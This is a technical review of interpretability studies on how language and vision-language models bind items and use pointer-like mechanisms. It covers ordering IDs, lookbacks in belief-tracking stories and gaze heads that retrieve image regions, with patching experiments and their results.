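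Merullo and colleagues could use a single direction to move the Name Mover Head's attention to the first or last item in a list, but not to most of those in between. This may be related to the "after 'and'" code, since only the last item follows "and". They then varied the dominant terms of three S-Inhibition Head components together, trying 21 values for each, or 9,261 combinations. Each item had its own region in this three-dimensional space, but the regions narrowed as the list grew and began to break up at nine or ten items.

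The researchers then set the three values to lie in the region for the right answer. Accuracy on lists of three items rose from 64% to 86%. On lists of eight, it rose to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on lists of four. The gains were smaller on the longest lists.

This intervention uses the position of the right answer, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 small could find that position itself. But the model still got about half of the eight-item lists wrong when given the position, so finding it can't be the only difficulty. Some of the errors must occur when the model represents the position or follows the pointer. The three components and the range of values may not have been the best choice, so the true limit could be higher.

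A similar problem appears in the binding IDs. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs IDs that were close together, LLaMA 13B could no longer tell the pairs apart, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. It answered reliably when the IDs were far apart. Both results suggest that a code with limited room becomes less reliable as it must distinguish more places, although the two studies tested different models and mechanisms.

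### Three routes to the same item

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the limits of order codes in newer models. Their texts contain up to 20 groups, such as a person and what they love ("Tim loves tea"). The researchers distinguish three routes from a question to its answer.

| Route | What the final token receives for the question "What does Tim love?" | How it finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the number of Tim's group | it leads to the item in that group |
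| Lexical | "Tim" | it leads to the item whose vector also contains "Tim" |
| Reflexive | a code for "tea" | it leads to "tea" itself |

Only the positional route uses a pointer as the four conditions define it. The lexical and reflexive routes both use copied content as a search term.

The researchers patched the final token's vector just before retrieval, using counterfactual inputs like the pair about Ann and Joe. The positional route determined the answer almost alone when it led to the first or last of 20 groups, but accounted for only about 20% of the answers when it led to a group in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one it pointed to, so the position signal was still present but imprecise.

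The code weakens more as the list gets longer. Feng and Steinhardt's clean results came from texts with two or three pairs, where every position is at or next to an end. On longer lists, a classifier trained on Gemma 2 2B's vectors easily recognised the first and last groups, but the vectors for the middle groups overlapped.

The answer's position in its group determines which of the other routes compensates. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can contain "Tim", because "Tim" comes first. A question about what Tim loves can therefore use the lexical route. The answer to "Who loves tea?" is "Tim", and the mask prevents the vector at "Tim" from containing the later word "tea". The model instead copies a code for "Tim" to "tea". It retrieves this code when the question mentions tea, then uses it to find "Tim".

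Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the three routes in a formula for the logit of the answer in group i:

logit_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

The positional, lexical and reflexive routes point to groups i_P, i_L and i_R, respectively. Each square bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the lexical and reflexive weights depend on the group. N is a bell curve whose width σ depends on the group's place in the list. A neighbouring group gets 14% of the peak value when σ is 0.5 and 95% when σ is 3, so at the larger width the position signal hardly distinguishes neighbouring groups.

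The formula was fitted to Gemma 2 2B on lists in which each group names a person, a style of music and an instrument. The scores below compare predicted and measured probabilities, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

| Version of the formula | Answer is first in its group | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three routes | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional route | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
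| Without the lexical route | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive route | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Only an exact position | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Predicting from the exact position alone does worse than assigning every group the same probability, because it puts all the probability on one group while the model often chooses a neighbour. Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged 150 interventions for each combination of groups before fitting the formula, so its score of 0.95 doesn't mean that it predicts 95% of individual answers.

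The researchers designed the patches to make the three routes disagree. In ordinary text, all three lead to the same item, so an imprecise position signal need not cause a mistake. When the researchers made the positional route and one other route point to the same item, Gemma 2 2B consistently answered with that item.

They also put filler sentences between the groups, which changes the distances but not the order. The pattern stayed much the same even when the text was ten times as long, which is good evidence against a simple distance code. In the longest texts, with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical route weakened, and almost no usable position signal remained in the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

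### How recent the models are

The evidence on binding IDs comes mainly from 2023 models. The work on multiple-choice letters used a 2022 model, and the experiments on list capacity used GPT-2 small, released in 2019. Dai and colleagues used Llama 2 and 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia. The study of the three routes has the broadest and most recent selection, with nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, but these all date from 2024.

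The overall pattern was the same in all nine models. In the Qwen family, the positional route was more effective in larger models, so results from small models may overstate how quickly the code fails in large ones. It is still unclear whether models from 2025 and 2026 rely on the three routes in similar proportions.

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) also supports a compact code for binding. It describes a subspace that represents relations between items and keeps its overall structure when the researchers shuffle the text. Shifting activations within this subspace still changes the model's answers in the expected way. These results make it less likely that such codes are specific to one text format, but they don't rule out an order code, because the items could occupy different points in the same subspace after shuffling.

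### Queries that carry a rule

Some questions identify an item by a property rather than by its place or by another item, as in "Which of these is a fruit?" In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found what they call filter heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The queries of these heads contain a rule for choosing items.

The researchers took the queries at the end of a prompt that asks for the fruit in one list and inserted them into a prompt that asks for the vehicle in another. The heads' attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit in the second list, and when 79 heads were patched at once, the model chose that fruit over the other items in 86.3% of cases. Since the two lists had no items in common, the queries can't have contained a copy of the answer.

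The queries can't have depended mainly on the fruit's position in the first list either. Sen Sharma and colleagues averaged the queries over versions of that list with the fruit in different positions, which removes information about any particular position. The averaging slightly improved the result, which suggests that individual queries do contain some order information. Queries from lists without any fruit also worked, with a success rate of 80%.

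In a second experiment, the researchers inserted the query for fruit, then swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model then chose the unrelated item in 432 of 552 cases (78.3%), which shows that the keys determine which item the heads select. The swap alone wouldn't distinguish a rule from a pointer, because a place code stored in the keys would move with them. The evidence for a rule comes mainly from the transfer between lists.

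If a fruit moves from second place to fourth, a pointer to second place still leads there. A rule that looks for a fruit finds it in its new place, but only if the attention keys contain the relevant property. The same 79 heads succeeded in 83.6% of cases when the rule concerned a person's profession, but in only 4.1% when it concerned rhymes.

The model needs these heads for simple selection. When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked the heads' access to the list, accuracy fell to 22.5% on questions the model had previously answered correctly, compared with 99.6% when they blocked random heads. For counting matching items, blocking the heads found for that task left accuracy at 89.8%, so the model must have another way to count.

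Filter heads also matter much less when the question comes before the list. The model can then check each item as it reads it and mark the ones that match. To test this, the researchers replaced the vectors of every item so that only one had such a mark. When they also patched the last two tokens from the counterfactual run in the early to middle layers, the model chose the marked item, even though it matched neither the original question nor the counterfactual one. In this format, the information about which item to choose is in the list itself, so patching the final token to look for a pointer can miss it.

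## Pointers, addresses and payloads in large language models

When a question comes after a story, a model has to store information from the story in a form it can later use to answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* traces how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model from Meta, does this for short stories about what people believe. Nikhil Prakash, Natalie Shapira and their colleagues found that the model marks important words with ordering IDs and later matches these IDs to retrieve the words, a pattern they call a lookback.

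### The steps of a lookback

1. The model forms a reference at an early token, such as the ordering ID "second character".
2. Attention copies the reference to a later token that holds something worth retrieving. This copy is the address, and the information beside it is the payload.
3. Attention also copies the reference to a token further on, where the model will need the payload. This copy is the pointer.
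4. Attention matches the pointer to the address and fetches the payload.

The pointer and the address can be different vectors, as long as the query a head computes from the pointer matches the key it computes from the address.

The researchers distinguish a lookback from an induction head by what the model copies. In a lookback, the address and the pointer come from the same source, whereas an induction head's query comes from a second occurrence of the token.

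Changing the source should therefore affect the two mechanisms differently. In a lookback, the address and pointer change together and still match, so the answer stays the same. In an induction head, changing the token's first occurrence affects only the key, so the match fails.

### One story, two lookbacks

In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first container and beer is the first drink, while Carla, the cup and the coffee are each second.

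The first step is the binding lookback. While reading the story, the model copies the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", where they form an address. The payload is the ordering ID of the coffee, "second drink", rather than the word itself. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model sends their ordering IDs to the final token as a pointer. Attention matches this pair to the address at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink".

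In the answer lookback, "second drink" becomes the pointer. It matches the same ordering ID at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word itself. The final token therefore reads from "coffee" twice, first to get the drink's position in the order and then to get the answer.

If the question asks what Carla believes the bottle contains, no drink has the IDs of Carla and the bottle as its address. The right answer is "unknown", because Carla can't see what Bob does. These questions are useful because in all the others the character, the object and the drink have the same rank, so a single code for "second" would be enough to answer them. When the researchers changed only the character's ordering ID in such a question, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to a drink, so the model must track the character separately from the object.

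### A third answer at the final token

The researchers wrote the two lookbacks as a short algorithm and worked out what it would output after each intervention. They made the corresponding patch in Llama and counted how often the model gave the same output. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories.

To find the answer pointer, they used a counterfactual story in which Carla first fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with another new drink. The question is still about Carla's cup, so the right answer is now "tea". They took the vector at the final token from the counterfactual run and patched it into the run on the original story, one layer at a time.

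| Content of the patched vector | Predicted answer | Layers where the model gave it |
|---|---|---|
| A request for the contents of Carla's cup | coffee | |
| A pointer to the first drink | beer | 34–52 |
| The finished answer | tea | after 56 |

"Beer" isn't the right answer to either story and doesn't occur in the counterfactual one, so the vector must contain a pointer to the first drink. After layer 56, the patch produced "tea" in all 80 cases, so the model follows the pointer between layers 52 and 56.

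The original story has only two drinks, so "beer" is the only wrong answer. A patch that merely disrupted the choice of "coffee" could sometimes produce "beer", though hardly this consistently. The researchers also found both lookbacks in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using a version with three characters, objects and drinks, which allows more wrong answers.

They also repeated the patches in Llama-3-70B-Instruct using learned subspaces. The results matched those from patching whole vectors, so the evidence for a pointer doesn't depend on a learned direction, and the dispute over illusory directions hardly affects it.

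### Finding the address and its source

To locate the addresses, the researchers kept the names, objects and drinks the same but reversed the order of the two sentences. They took the vector at "beer" from the reversed story, where beer is the second drink, and inserted it at "beer" in the original. They did the same for "coffee". This swapped the two words' ordering IDs without moving the words, and the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer". The effect was strongest at layers 33 to 38.

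The algorithm doesn't explain why the effect is weaker after layer 38. The swap also exchanges the addresses for the answer lookback, so it should keep working until about layer 52. The effect may weaken because the heads in the second step partly rely on a drink's position in the text. With rotary embeddings, moving a vector doesn't move that position with it.

The source was easier to test. The researchers replaced the vectors at the characters and objects in the story with vectors for the same words in the opposite order, and left the vectors at the drinks unchanged. This changed the pointer but not the addresses, and the model gave the other drink. The replacement worked at layers 20 to 34.

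When the drink vectors were not held fixed, the same patch mostly left the answer unchanged. A lookback predicts this result because the new reference reaches both the address and the pointer. An unchanged answer alone could also mean that the patched vectors were irrelevant, but the first version of the experiment rules that out.

| Layers | Tokens | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | characters and objects in the story | source references |
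| 33–38 | drinks | addresses, with the drinks' ordering IDs as payloads |
| by 34 | final token | pointer for the binding lookback |
| 34–52 | final token | ordering ID of the right drink |
| after 56 | final token | the drink itself |

### When one character can see another

A second set of stories adds statements such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." Bob now knows that the cup contains coffee, so he has a belief about a container he never touched.

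The researchers propose a third lookback for this case, in which the model forms a visibility ID at the sentence that describes who can see whom. One copy stays there as an address, and another goes to the question as a pointer. To test this, they took vectors from a story in which the character can see the action, inserted them into a story in which he can't, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink.

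| Patched tokens | Layers where the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The visibility sentence | 10–23 |
| The question and the tokens after it | after 31 |
| Both | from 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch works alone. The researchers conclude that patching only one side leaves the address and pointer mismatched, so the model can't retrieve the payload.

This gap is weaker evidence for a pointer than the third answer, because ordinary copying could also produce it. Suppose several heads in layers 24 to 31 each copy part of the information from the visibility sentence to the question. At layer 28, patching only the sentence wouldn't change the parts already copied, and patching only the question wouldn't change the parts copied later. Patching both would work at every layer, as it does in the experiment.

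The payload is also uncertain. When the researchers blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences, the patches worked less often, even after the layers where the model forms ordering IDs for the characters. They speculate that the payload is the observed character's ordering ID. A story with three characters could test this, because pointers to different people would lead to different drinks. But none of the three models they studied could consistently answer visibility questions about three characters.

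### Other models and less uniform stories

The stories come from four templates, filled from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 contents. The researchers chose models that could do the task and patched only examples that the model answered correctly. Only three of the 15 models they evaluated scored above 80% both with and without visibility statements. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72% without them and 31% with them. The experiments therefore don't show whether weaker models have faulty lookbacks or use another method.

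Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same overall pattern as the 70B model when the researchers patched whole vectors. The researchers didn't have the computing resources to repeat the subspace experiments on these two models. The mechanism therefore appears in two model families and across a wide range of sizes, but the evidence for compact codes comes mainly from one model.

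BigToM, an existing dataset of more varied stories about beliefs, provides a better test of whether the templates matter. In one pair, the original story mentions "oat milk" first and "almond milk" second, and the answer is "almond milk". The counterfactual story is on a different topic, and its answer is "thrilling plot", the first of its two options. Patching the final token at layers 33 to 51 made the 70B model answer "oat milk", and patching it after layer 59 made the model answer "thrilling plot".

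These layers are close to those in the template stories, but the subspaces differ, so a classifier or direction fitted to one set of stories could miss a pointer in the other. The researchers call the BigToM evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories don't allow all the changes that the full set of experiments requires.

The study also doesn't identify individual heads through intervention. The researchers compared the query weights of every head with the subspace that carries the answer pointer, and the closest matches were in the later layers, where they expected retrieval to happen. This comparison shows which heads are well suited to reading the pointer, but not which ones the model uses to do so.

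### Heads that carry positions between boxes

Prakash and colleagues' earlier work on boxes in Llama-7B provides evidence about individual heads. The 72 heads in their circuit form four groups. To test whether the circuit was complete, they knocked out each group in the full model, which normally answers 66% of the questions correctly.

| Group | Heads | Works at | Information it passes on | Accuracy without the group |
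|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Reader | 5 | the box label in the list | unclear | 58% |
| Position Detector | 20 | the box label in the question | position | 4% |
| Position Transmitter | 7 | the final token | position | 23% |
| Value Fetcher | 40 | the final token | the object | 19% |

Losing the 20 Position Detector heads did more damage than losing all 40 Value Fetchers. This would make sense if backup heads can still fetch an object once the pointer is available, but few other heads can supply a missing pointer.

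The circuit describes the pointer's route more fully than the address. None of its heads operates at the object's own token, so it doesn't show how the model writes an address there.

Prakash and colleagues tried to find out what the position signal encodes by patching the Position Transmitter heads with activations from slightly altered lists. They scored how often the model named the object at the expected place. With seven boxes, random guessing would score 14%.

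| Change to the list that supplied the signal | Success |
|---|---|
| An extra comma after each object | 36% |
| Random text at the start | 35% |
| An extra box and object at the end | 31% |
| An extra box and object at the start | 25% |
| "Box C contains the disk" instead of "the disk is in Box C" | 16% |
| "Is not in" instead of "is in" | 18% |

Random text at the start made no more difference than a few commas, which is evidence against a code that counts tokens. An extra box at the start lowered the score more, as one would expect from a code that counts boxes in order, because the expected answer ignored the extra box. The last two rows are harder to explain with order alone, because rewording the relation doesn't change which box comes fourth. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the model numbers the pairs from the start while also tracking how each object relates to its box.

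Even their best test succeeded in only 38% of cases. The patch replaced the output of just a few heads, while the experiments on beliefs replaced everything at the final token. These heads carry a pointer, but the model must have other ways to find the object.

The code seems fairly stable under fine-tuning. Goat-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, answers 82% of the box questions correctly. Prakash and colleagues inserted the output of Goat-7B's heads into Llama-7B on the same question. The Value Fetchers alone raised Llama-7B to Goat-7B's level, and the Position Transmitters also produced a large gain. Llama-7B could therefore use pointers from the fine-tuned model, which would be unlikely if the two had developed different codes.

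### Pointers after a swap

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies boxes whose contents change. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then swaps the contents of R and S, so when the model is asked what is in R, the right answer is "sock".

The researchers found that the model keeps the original pairs and applies the swap when it answers, rather than storing the new arrangement as soon as it reads about the swap. In Gemma-9B, information about the two boxes reached the final token mainly through the swap sentence and the question, while the word "sock" came directly from its original place in the list.

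Researchers identified 38 of the model's 672 attention heads that together reached 89% accuracy on their own, compared with 34% for random sets of 38 heads and 100% for the full model. They then patched only the attention patterns of these heads. Such a patch can change where a head attends but can't bring in a word from another text.

In one test, the counterfactual text contained different objects, but its answer was in the same place as in the original. Patching the attention patterns of one group of heads raised the logit of the counterfactual answer, "egg", by only 0.26. In the other test, the counterfactual answer was in the first place, where the original text has "rabbit". The same patch raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79.

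This is direct evidence that these heads affect where the model reads from. Oh and Demberg also found circuits for the task in Gemma3-12B, Llama3.2-3B and Llama3.1-8B, although the codes looked different. In the Gemma models, both queries and keys clearly contained the binding information, while in the Llama models it was mainly in the keys.

### Symbols that lead back to words

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern in a task without characters or boxes. Each prompt gave Llama3-70B two complete triples and one incomplete one, all made of random words. In one version of the task, the third word of each triple repeated the first (ABA), and in the other it repeated the second (ABB). The model completed the last triple correctly 95% of the time.

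The researchers propose three stages:

- Symbol abstraction heads in early layers detect which words in a triple match and write a code for the role of the repeated word.
- Symbolic induction heads in middle layers use the earlier triples to predict which role comes next.
- Retrieval heads in later layers attend to the word with that role and copy it.

Yang and colleagues compare the last stage to dereferencing a pointer in a computer program.

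Their main patching experiment also produces an answer that neither input would give. Suppose the original text is "cat dog cat, sun cup sun, pen hat" and the counterfactual is "dog cat cat, cup sun sun, hat pen". The right completion is "pen" in both, because the third word repeats the first word in the original and the second word in the counterfactual. If the patched heads carry a copy of the answer, the output should stay "pen", but if they carry the role, the model should repeat the second word of the original's last triple, "hat". The researchers identified the first two groups of heads by how far they moved the logits toward this kind of answer.

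Attention patterns fit the account, and disabling the heads with the largest effects in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. The symbolic induction heads also appear to be largely distinct from ordinary induction heads, since scores for the two behaviours had a correlation of only 0.13 across the model's heads.

It's less clear that the signal encodes a position. The scores correlated much more strongly, at 0.82, with a measure of whether a head carries a function vector, a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. The rule "repeat the second word" both describes the task and gives the answer's position. An experimenter could separate the two by adding an irrelevant word to the start of the last triple. The model would then choose the wrong word if the signal encodes a position, but might still choose the right one if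 it encodes the rule.

The outputs of the first two groups also retained some information about the particular words, so the symbols weren't completely abstract. The patching scores come from only 20 prompts that the model answered correctly. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) adds some support. Its researchers trained their own model and found three candidate symbol abstraction heads in the first layer, with the same attention patterns and the same effects under patching.

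### Why a model might store addresses

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* suggests that such a mechanism develops because a model processes each text in order during training, without access to what comes next. Working out the answer to every possible question in advance would be wasteful. It's more useful to put addresses beside information that might matter later, then use them to retrieve what the later text requires.

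Because of the attention mask, the vector at "coffee" can't depend on a question that comes afterwards, so the model has to select the drink later. The results on swapped boxes also fit this argument, since the model seems to postpone even an update that it could make before the question.

But the argument doesn't explain why the model uses ordering IDs. It could instead put "Carla" and "cup" beside "coffee" and search for those words when the question arrives, which wouldn't require having the question in advance either. The argument also doesn't explain why the model needs two lookbacks. The binding lookback already reads from the token "coffee", so in principle it could fetch the word immediately.

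The prompts in the experiments also indicate in advance what kind of information the model should store. Before each story, the instructions tell the model to track what every character believes and to expect a question about the contents of a container, but they don't specify which character or container.

A simple test would put the full question before the story. If the model uses a lookback because it doesn't know the question while reading, it could now mark the right drink as it reads, and patching the final token should no longer give the third answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues' results on lists support this prediction, but filter heads search by a property rather than follow a pointer, so lookbacks may behave differently.

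If the model still used the lookback after this change, the explanation could still be right, because a model may keep a mechanism it learned from texts where the question comes later. A stronger test would have to change the training. Researchers could train two small models on the same stories, one with the question always first and one with it always last, and check whether only the second develops addresses.

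Alternatively, the addresses may be a by-product of predicting the next word. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two reasons why earlier tokens contain information that helps later ones. With "pre-caching", the model computes something at one token because it will help with a later prediction, even if it doesn't help with the current one. With "breadcrumbs", information useful for the current prediction also happens to be useful later.

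Storing addresses for questions the model has not yet seen would be pre-caching. The study found that a transformer can learn to pre-cache on artificial data, but that breadcrumbs explained more of the behaviour on natural language, especially in smaller models. Pre-caching became more important as models grew, so the 70B and 405B models may well do more of it.

Myopic training could separate the two explanations. It optimises the computation at each token only for predicting the next token, so later predictions can't shape what the model stores. If a myopically trained model still placed ordering IDs beside the drinks, the IDs would be useful for predicting the next token, and we wouldn't need the unknown question to explain them. If only a normally trained model placed them there, the case that the unknown question explains them would be much stronger.

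## Pointers to image regions in vision-language models

In a vision-language model (VLM), a vision encoder turns small patches of the image into vectors called image tokens. These often enter the language model before the question, so the model has to find the relevant part of the image afterwards, just as a language model has to find the relevant part of a story that comes before its question.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next*, a 2026 preprint, traces this process in Qwen3-VL-8B, whose language model has 36 layers of 32 attention heads. It attributes three steps to three sets of heads: finding the right region, carrying a pointer to it, and following the pointer.

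### Five possible answers

Each image is a strip of four panels, each containing a shape with a capital letter inside it. The question asks for the letter inside one of the shapes. The prompt ends with "Answer:", so the model produces the letter at the colon. It answers 98.9% of the questions correctly.

The researchers used only 21 letters because the model sometimes misread the other five, such as Q and J. With all 26 letters, most of its errors were letters that weren't in the image. In 97.6% of these errors, heads known to read image regions still attended to the correct panel, so the model can find the right place and still misread the letter there.

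The two inputs in each pair contain the same four shapes in different orders, all eight letters differ, and the questions are about different shapes. The following pair is an example.

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | star: T | heart: P | circle: K | square: R | star | T |
| Counterfactual input | square: A | circle: N | heart: D | star: V | heart | D |

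As in the boxes example, each kind of information that a patch could transfer leads to its own answer.

| Answer after the patch | What the patch transferred |
|---|---|
| T | nothing that affected the answer |
| D | a copy of the counterfactual answer |
| K | a pointer to the third panel |
| P | the request for the heart, which the model then found in the original image |
| R | the counterfactual layout, in which the star is in the fourth panel |

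The researchers first patched the whole residual stream vector at the colon, one layer at a time. Up to layer 20, the model still answered T in at least 99.6% of cases. At layers 23 to 29 it mostly answered K, peaking at 78.6% at layer 24, and from layer 30 it answered D in at least 95% of cases. The colon therefore holds a pointer for about seven layers before it holds the letter. The answers P and R stayed below 7% at every layer, so the model has already found the panel by the time the information reaches the colon.

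It finds the panel at the single token that names the shape. Patching that token in early layers transferred the request, and patching it around layer 20 transferred the pointer, although the pointer determined the answer in only 36.1% of cases. None of the tokens between the shape word and the colon changed the answer when patched alone.

### Finding, carrying and following the pointer

To find the heads responsible, the researchers patched each of the 1,152 heads separately on 200 pairs and ranked them by how much they raised the logit of the expected letter. They used another 100 pairs to decide how many of the top heads to keep, and tested the chosen sets on 500 new pairs.

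Sixteen binding heads, in layers 15 to 21, find the panel. Patching their outputs at the shape word changed the answer to K in 85.9% of cases, versus at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers. Sixteen relay heads at the colon then fetch the pointer from the earlier text. Patching the values they read changed the answer to K in 87.5% of cases. Finally, 32 gaze heads at the colon use the pointer to attend to the panel and retrieve its letter. Patching only their queries changed the answer to K in 74.0% of cases.

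Patching the queries, keys and values separately shows how the three sets work differently. The table gives the most common answer for the example pair.

| Patched | Binding heads | Relay heads | Gaze heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | P (81.0%) | T (86.9%) | K (74.0%) |
| Keys | R (83.1%) | T (99.2%) | T (93.2%) |
| Values | T (95.4%) | K (87.5%) | A (93.7%) |

The query and key results for the binding heads come from the eight heads with the strongest effect in each case, seven of which are binding heads.

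Binding heads search by content, using queries that contain the requested shape and keys that show which panel has it. Changing either changes where the heads attend, and patching both together moved the pointer in 95.0% of cases. But when these heads attended to the usual panel and read its values from the other image, the answer stayed the same. The values must therefore encode the panel's location, which is the same in both images, rather than its letter.

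The gaze heads follow a pointer to a place in the image and fetch the payload there. As expected, using keys from the other image made little difference, because the panels are in the same places in both images even though the shapes have moved. Using values from the other image changed the answer to A, the letter in that image's first panel, which is also expected if the heads fetch the payload.

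For the relay heads, only the values matter much, because the queries and keys determine where the heads read the pointer, and that text position is the same for both questions.

Two further tests connect the three sets. In the first, the researchers patched the binding heads in one run, then started a fresh run on the original input in which only the relay heads could read the shape word's values from the patched run. The answer still changed to K in 89.0% of cases, so this connection alone was enough to carry the pointer. In the second, the researchers kept the binding patch but gave the relay heads the original values, and the model answered T in 99.8% of cases.

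The second test held the gaze heads' queries at their original values while the patched binding heads sent a pointer to the third panel. The model kept its own answer, T, in 98.4% of cases. When the test instead fixed the queries of the same number of random heads, the pointer still took effect in 86.5% of cases. The pointer therefore acts by changing where the gaze heads attend, as the third condition for a pointer requires.

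The three names describe what heads do at particular tokens, and a head can have more than one. Four of the binding heads and four of the relay heads are also listed as gaze heads.

The gaze heads can fetch something closer to a concept than to a word. In a version with coloured shapes and no letters, the researchers took the gaze heads' outputs from a run with a different image and a question in another language, and patched them into the original run. In 82.0% of cases, the model named the shape from the other image but answered in the original question's language, which a separate set of 16 heads supplies.

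With small drawings of objects, the same patch transferred the object in only 9.8% of cases. In another 15.5%, the model named an object from its own image, the one in the panel that the other question asked about. Evidently, some gaze heads pass on part of the pointer, and later heads use it to read the image again.

### The letter also travels as a copy

The model can answer without the gaze heads, although the results so far suggest otherwise. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the image at the colon, 88.2% of the answers survived.

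When the researchers repeated their search with the gaze heads blocked, they did not find the obvious explanation, backup heads like those that replace the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. Even with every head at the colon blocked from the image, 98.5% of the answers survived, so the letter must already have been somewhere in the text.

The tokens between the shape word and the colon also read the letter from the image, and the colon can get it from them. Blocking only those tokens from the image left 96.4% of the answers intact, but blocking the gaze heads as well left 2.6%.

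| Blocked from the image | Answers that survived |
|---|---|
| The gaze heads at the colon | 88.2% |
| All heads at the colon | 98.5% |
| The tokens between the shape word and the colon | 96.4% |
| Those tokens and the gaze heads | 2.6% |

The model therefore uses both a pointer and a copy for the same letter, and either is usually enough. A researcher who only disabled the gaze heads would conclude that they hardly matter, and one who only patched their queries could miss that the model also copies the letter.

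When the two routes carry different letters, the gaze heads seem to determine the answer. Patching their queries usually changes it, even though the tokens in between have already copied the original letter from the image. That copy could also explain why the patch succeeds in only 74.0% of cases. Patching more heads doesn't help much, since the success rate on the validation pairs stayed between 73.5% and 76.5% for any number from 16 to 256. Repeating the patch while blocking the tokens in between from attending to the image would test whether the copy is responsible.

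The pointer also has two routes, one directly from the shape word to the colon and one through the tokens in between. Nearly all answers stayed correct when the colon couldn't attend to the shape word, and 90.6% stayed correct when the tokens in between couldn't attend to it. With both routes blocked, accuracy fell to 25.3%, about the same as choosing one of the four panels at random.

### A cursor for lists

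In a second task, each question has several answers. The strip has six panels, and the requested shape appears in four of them. The model lists the letters of those four panels from left to right, separated by commas, so after each letter it has to find the next matching panel.

At each comma, the model has to work out its progress again from the letters it has already written. It can't keep updating a running record because whatever a token computes in one layer is available to later tokens only in higher layers. The record would have to move up at least one layer with every answer, and it would soon run out of layers.

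The researchers considered whether this progress could be a count of the answers, a set of finished panels, or a position up to which the list is complete. They built a pair of inputs for which each possibility would lead to a different answer. The original input has hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6, with the letters Y, T, E and W, and the model has written nothing yet. In the counterfactual run, the model has written the letters from panels 2 and 4. The researchers patched the vector from the latest comma in this run into the colon of the original run.

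| Form of progress | Predicted next letter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers are finished | E, in the third heart | 77.8–90.8% at layers 13–18 |
| Panels 2 and 4 are finished | Y, in the first heart | at most 1.2% at layers 20–21 |
| Everything up to panel 4 is finished | W, in the first heart after panel 4 | 98.4% at layer 20, 97.6% at layer 21 |

So the comma first holds a count and then, by layer 20, a position, called the cursor. The counterfactual run's next answer was in panel 5, which has no heart in the original image, so W can't come from a pointer to that answer.

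The cursor comes largely from the binding heads, which now act at the last letter the model wrote. The researchers gave these heads the keys from an image in which that letter was one panel further to the right. The model then skipped a panel in 84.2% of cases, while the same change to random heads had no effect. When the next matching panel contained the same letter, the model wrote it again in 95.8% of lists, which shows that the cursor marks the panel rather than the letter.

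The cursor meets the first three conditions for a pointer: it depends on the place, it doesn't depend on the letter there, and it acts through the gaze heads' queries. But the gaze heads fetch the next matching panel, not the one the cursor marks. In this respect the cursor resembles the position signal in GPT-2 small, which marks a name to avoid, except that here another step has to select one of several remaining panels.

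The researchers found no small set of heads that makes this choice. It seems to be spread over many heads in layers 20 to 25, and the model also tends to go wrong at this step. On longer, ten-panel strips, the most common error was to skip a matching panel. When the model made those errors, a probe could still read the last written panel correctly in 92.1% of cases, but the gaze heads attended most to the correct next panel in only 25.4%.

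Besides the cursor, the model also keeps track of its earlier answers. When the researchers supplied the letters of the third and then the first matching panel, the model continued with the second panel in 95.6% of lists and didn't repeat the third. When the output already contained the second panel's letter followed by the first's, blocking the comma's attention to the second panel's letter made the model write that letter again in 52.8% of cases. The experiment with hearts shows that the patched vector at layers 20 and 21 doesn't contain a set of panels, but the model can still tell which panels are finished by attending to the letters in its own output.

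The researchers also wrote the cursor directly into the model. For each panel, they averaged the vectors at commas where that panel was the last one written, then inserted the average at the colon without using a second input. The list then started after the chosen panel in about 97% of images. The differences between panels occupied only five dimensions, but adding one of these differences had no effect unless the researchers also added the much larger difference between a typical comma and a typical colon. A search for a single effective direction could therefore easily have missed the cursor.

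### Where the addresses come from

A pointer to a panel needs a matching address at the panel's image tokens. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* leaves the vision encoder unchanged, so it doesn't show what writes these addresses.

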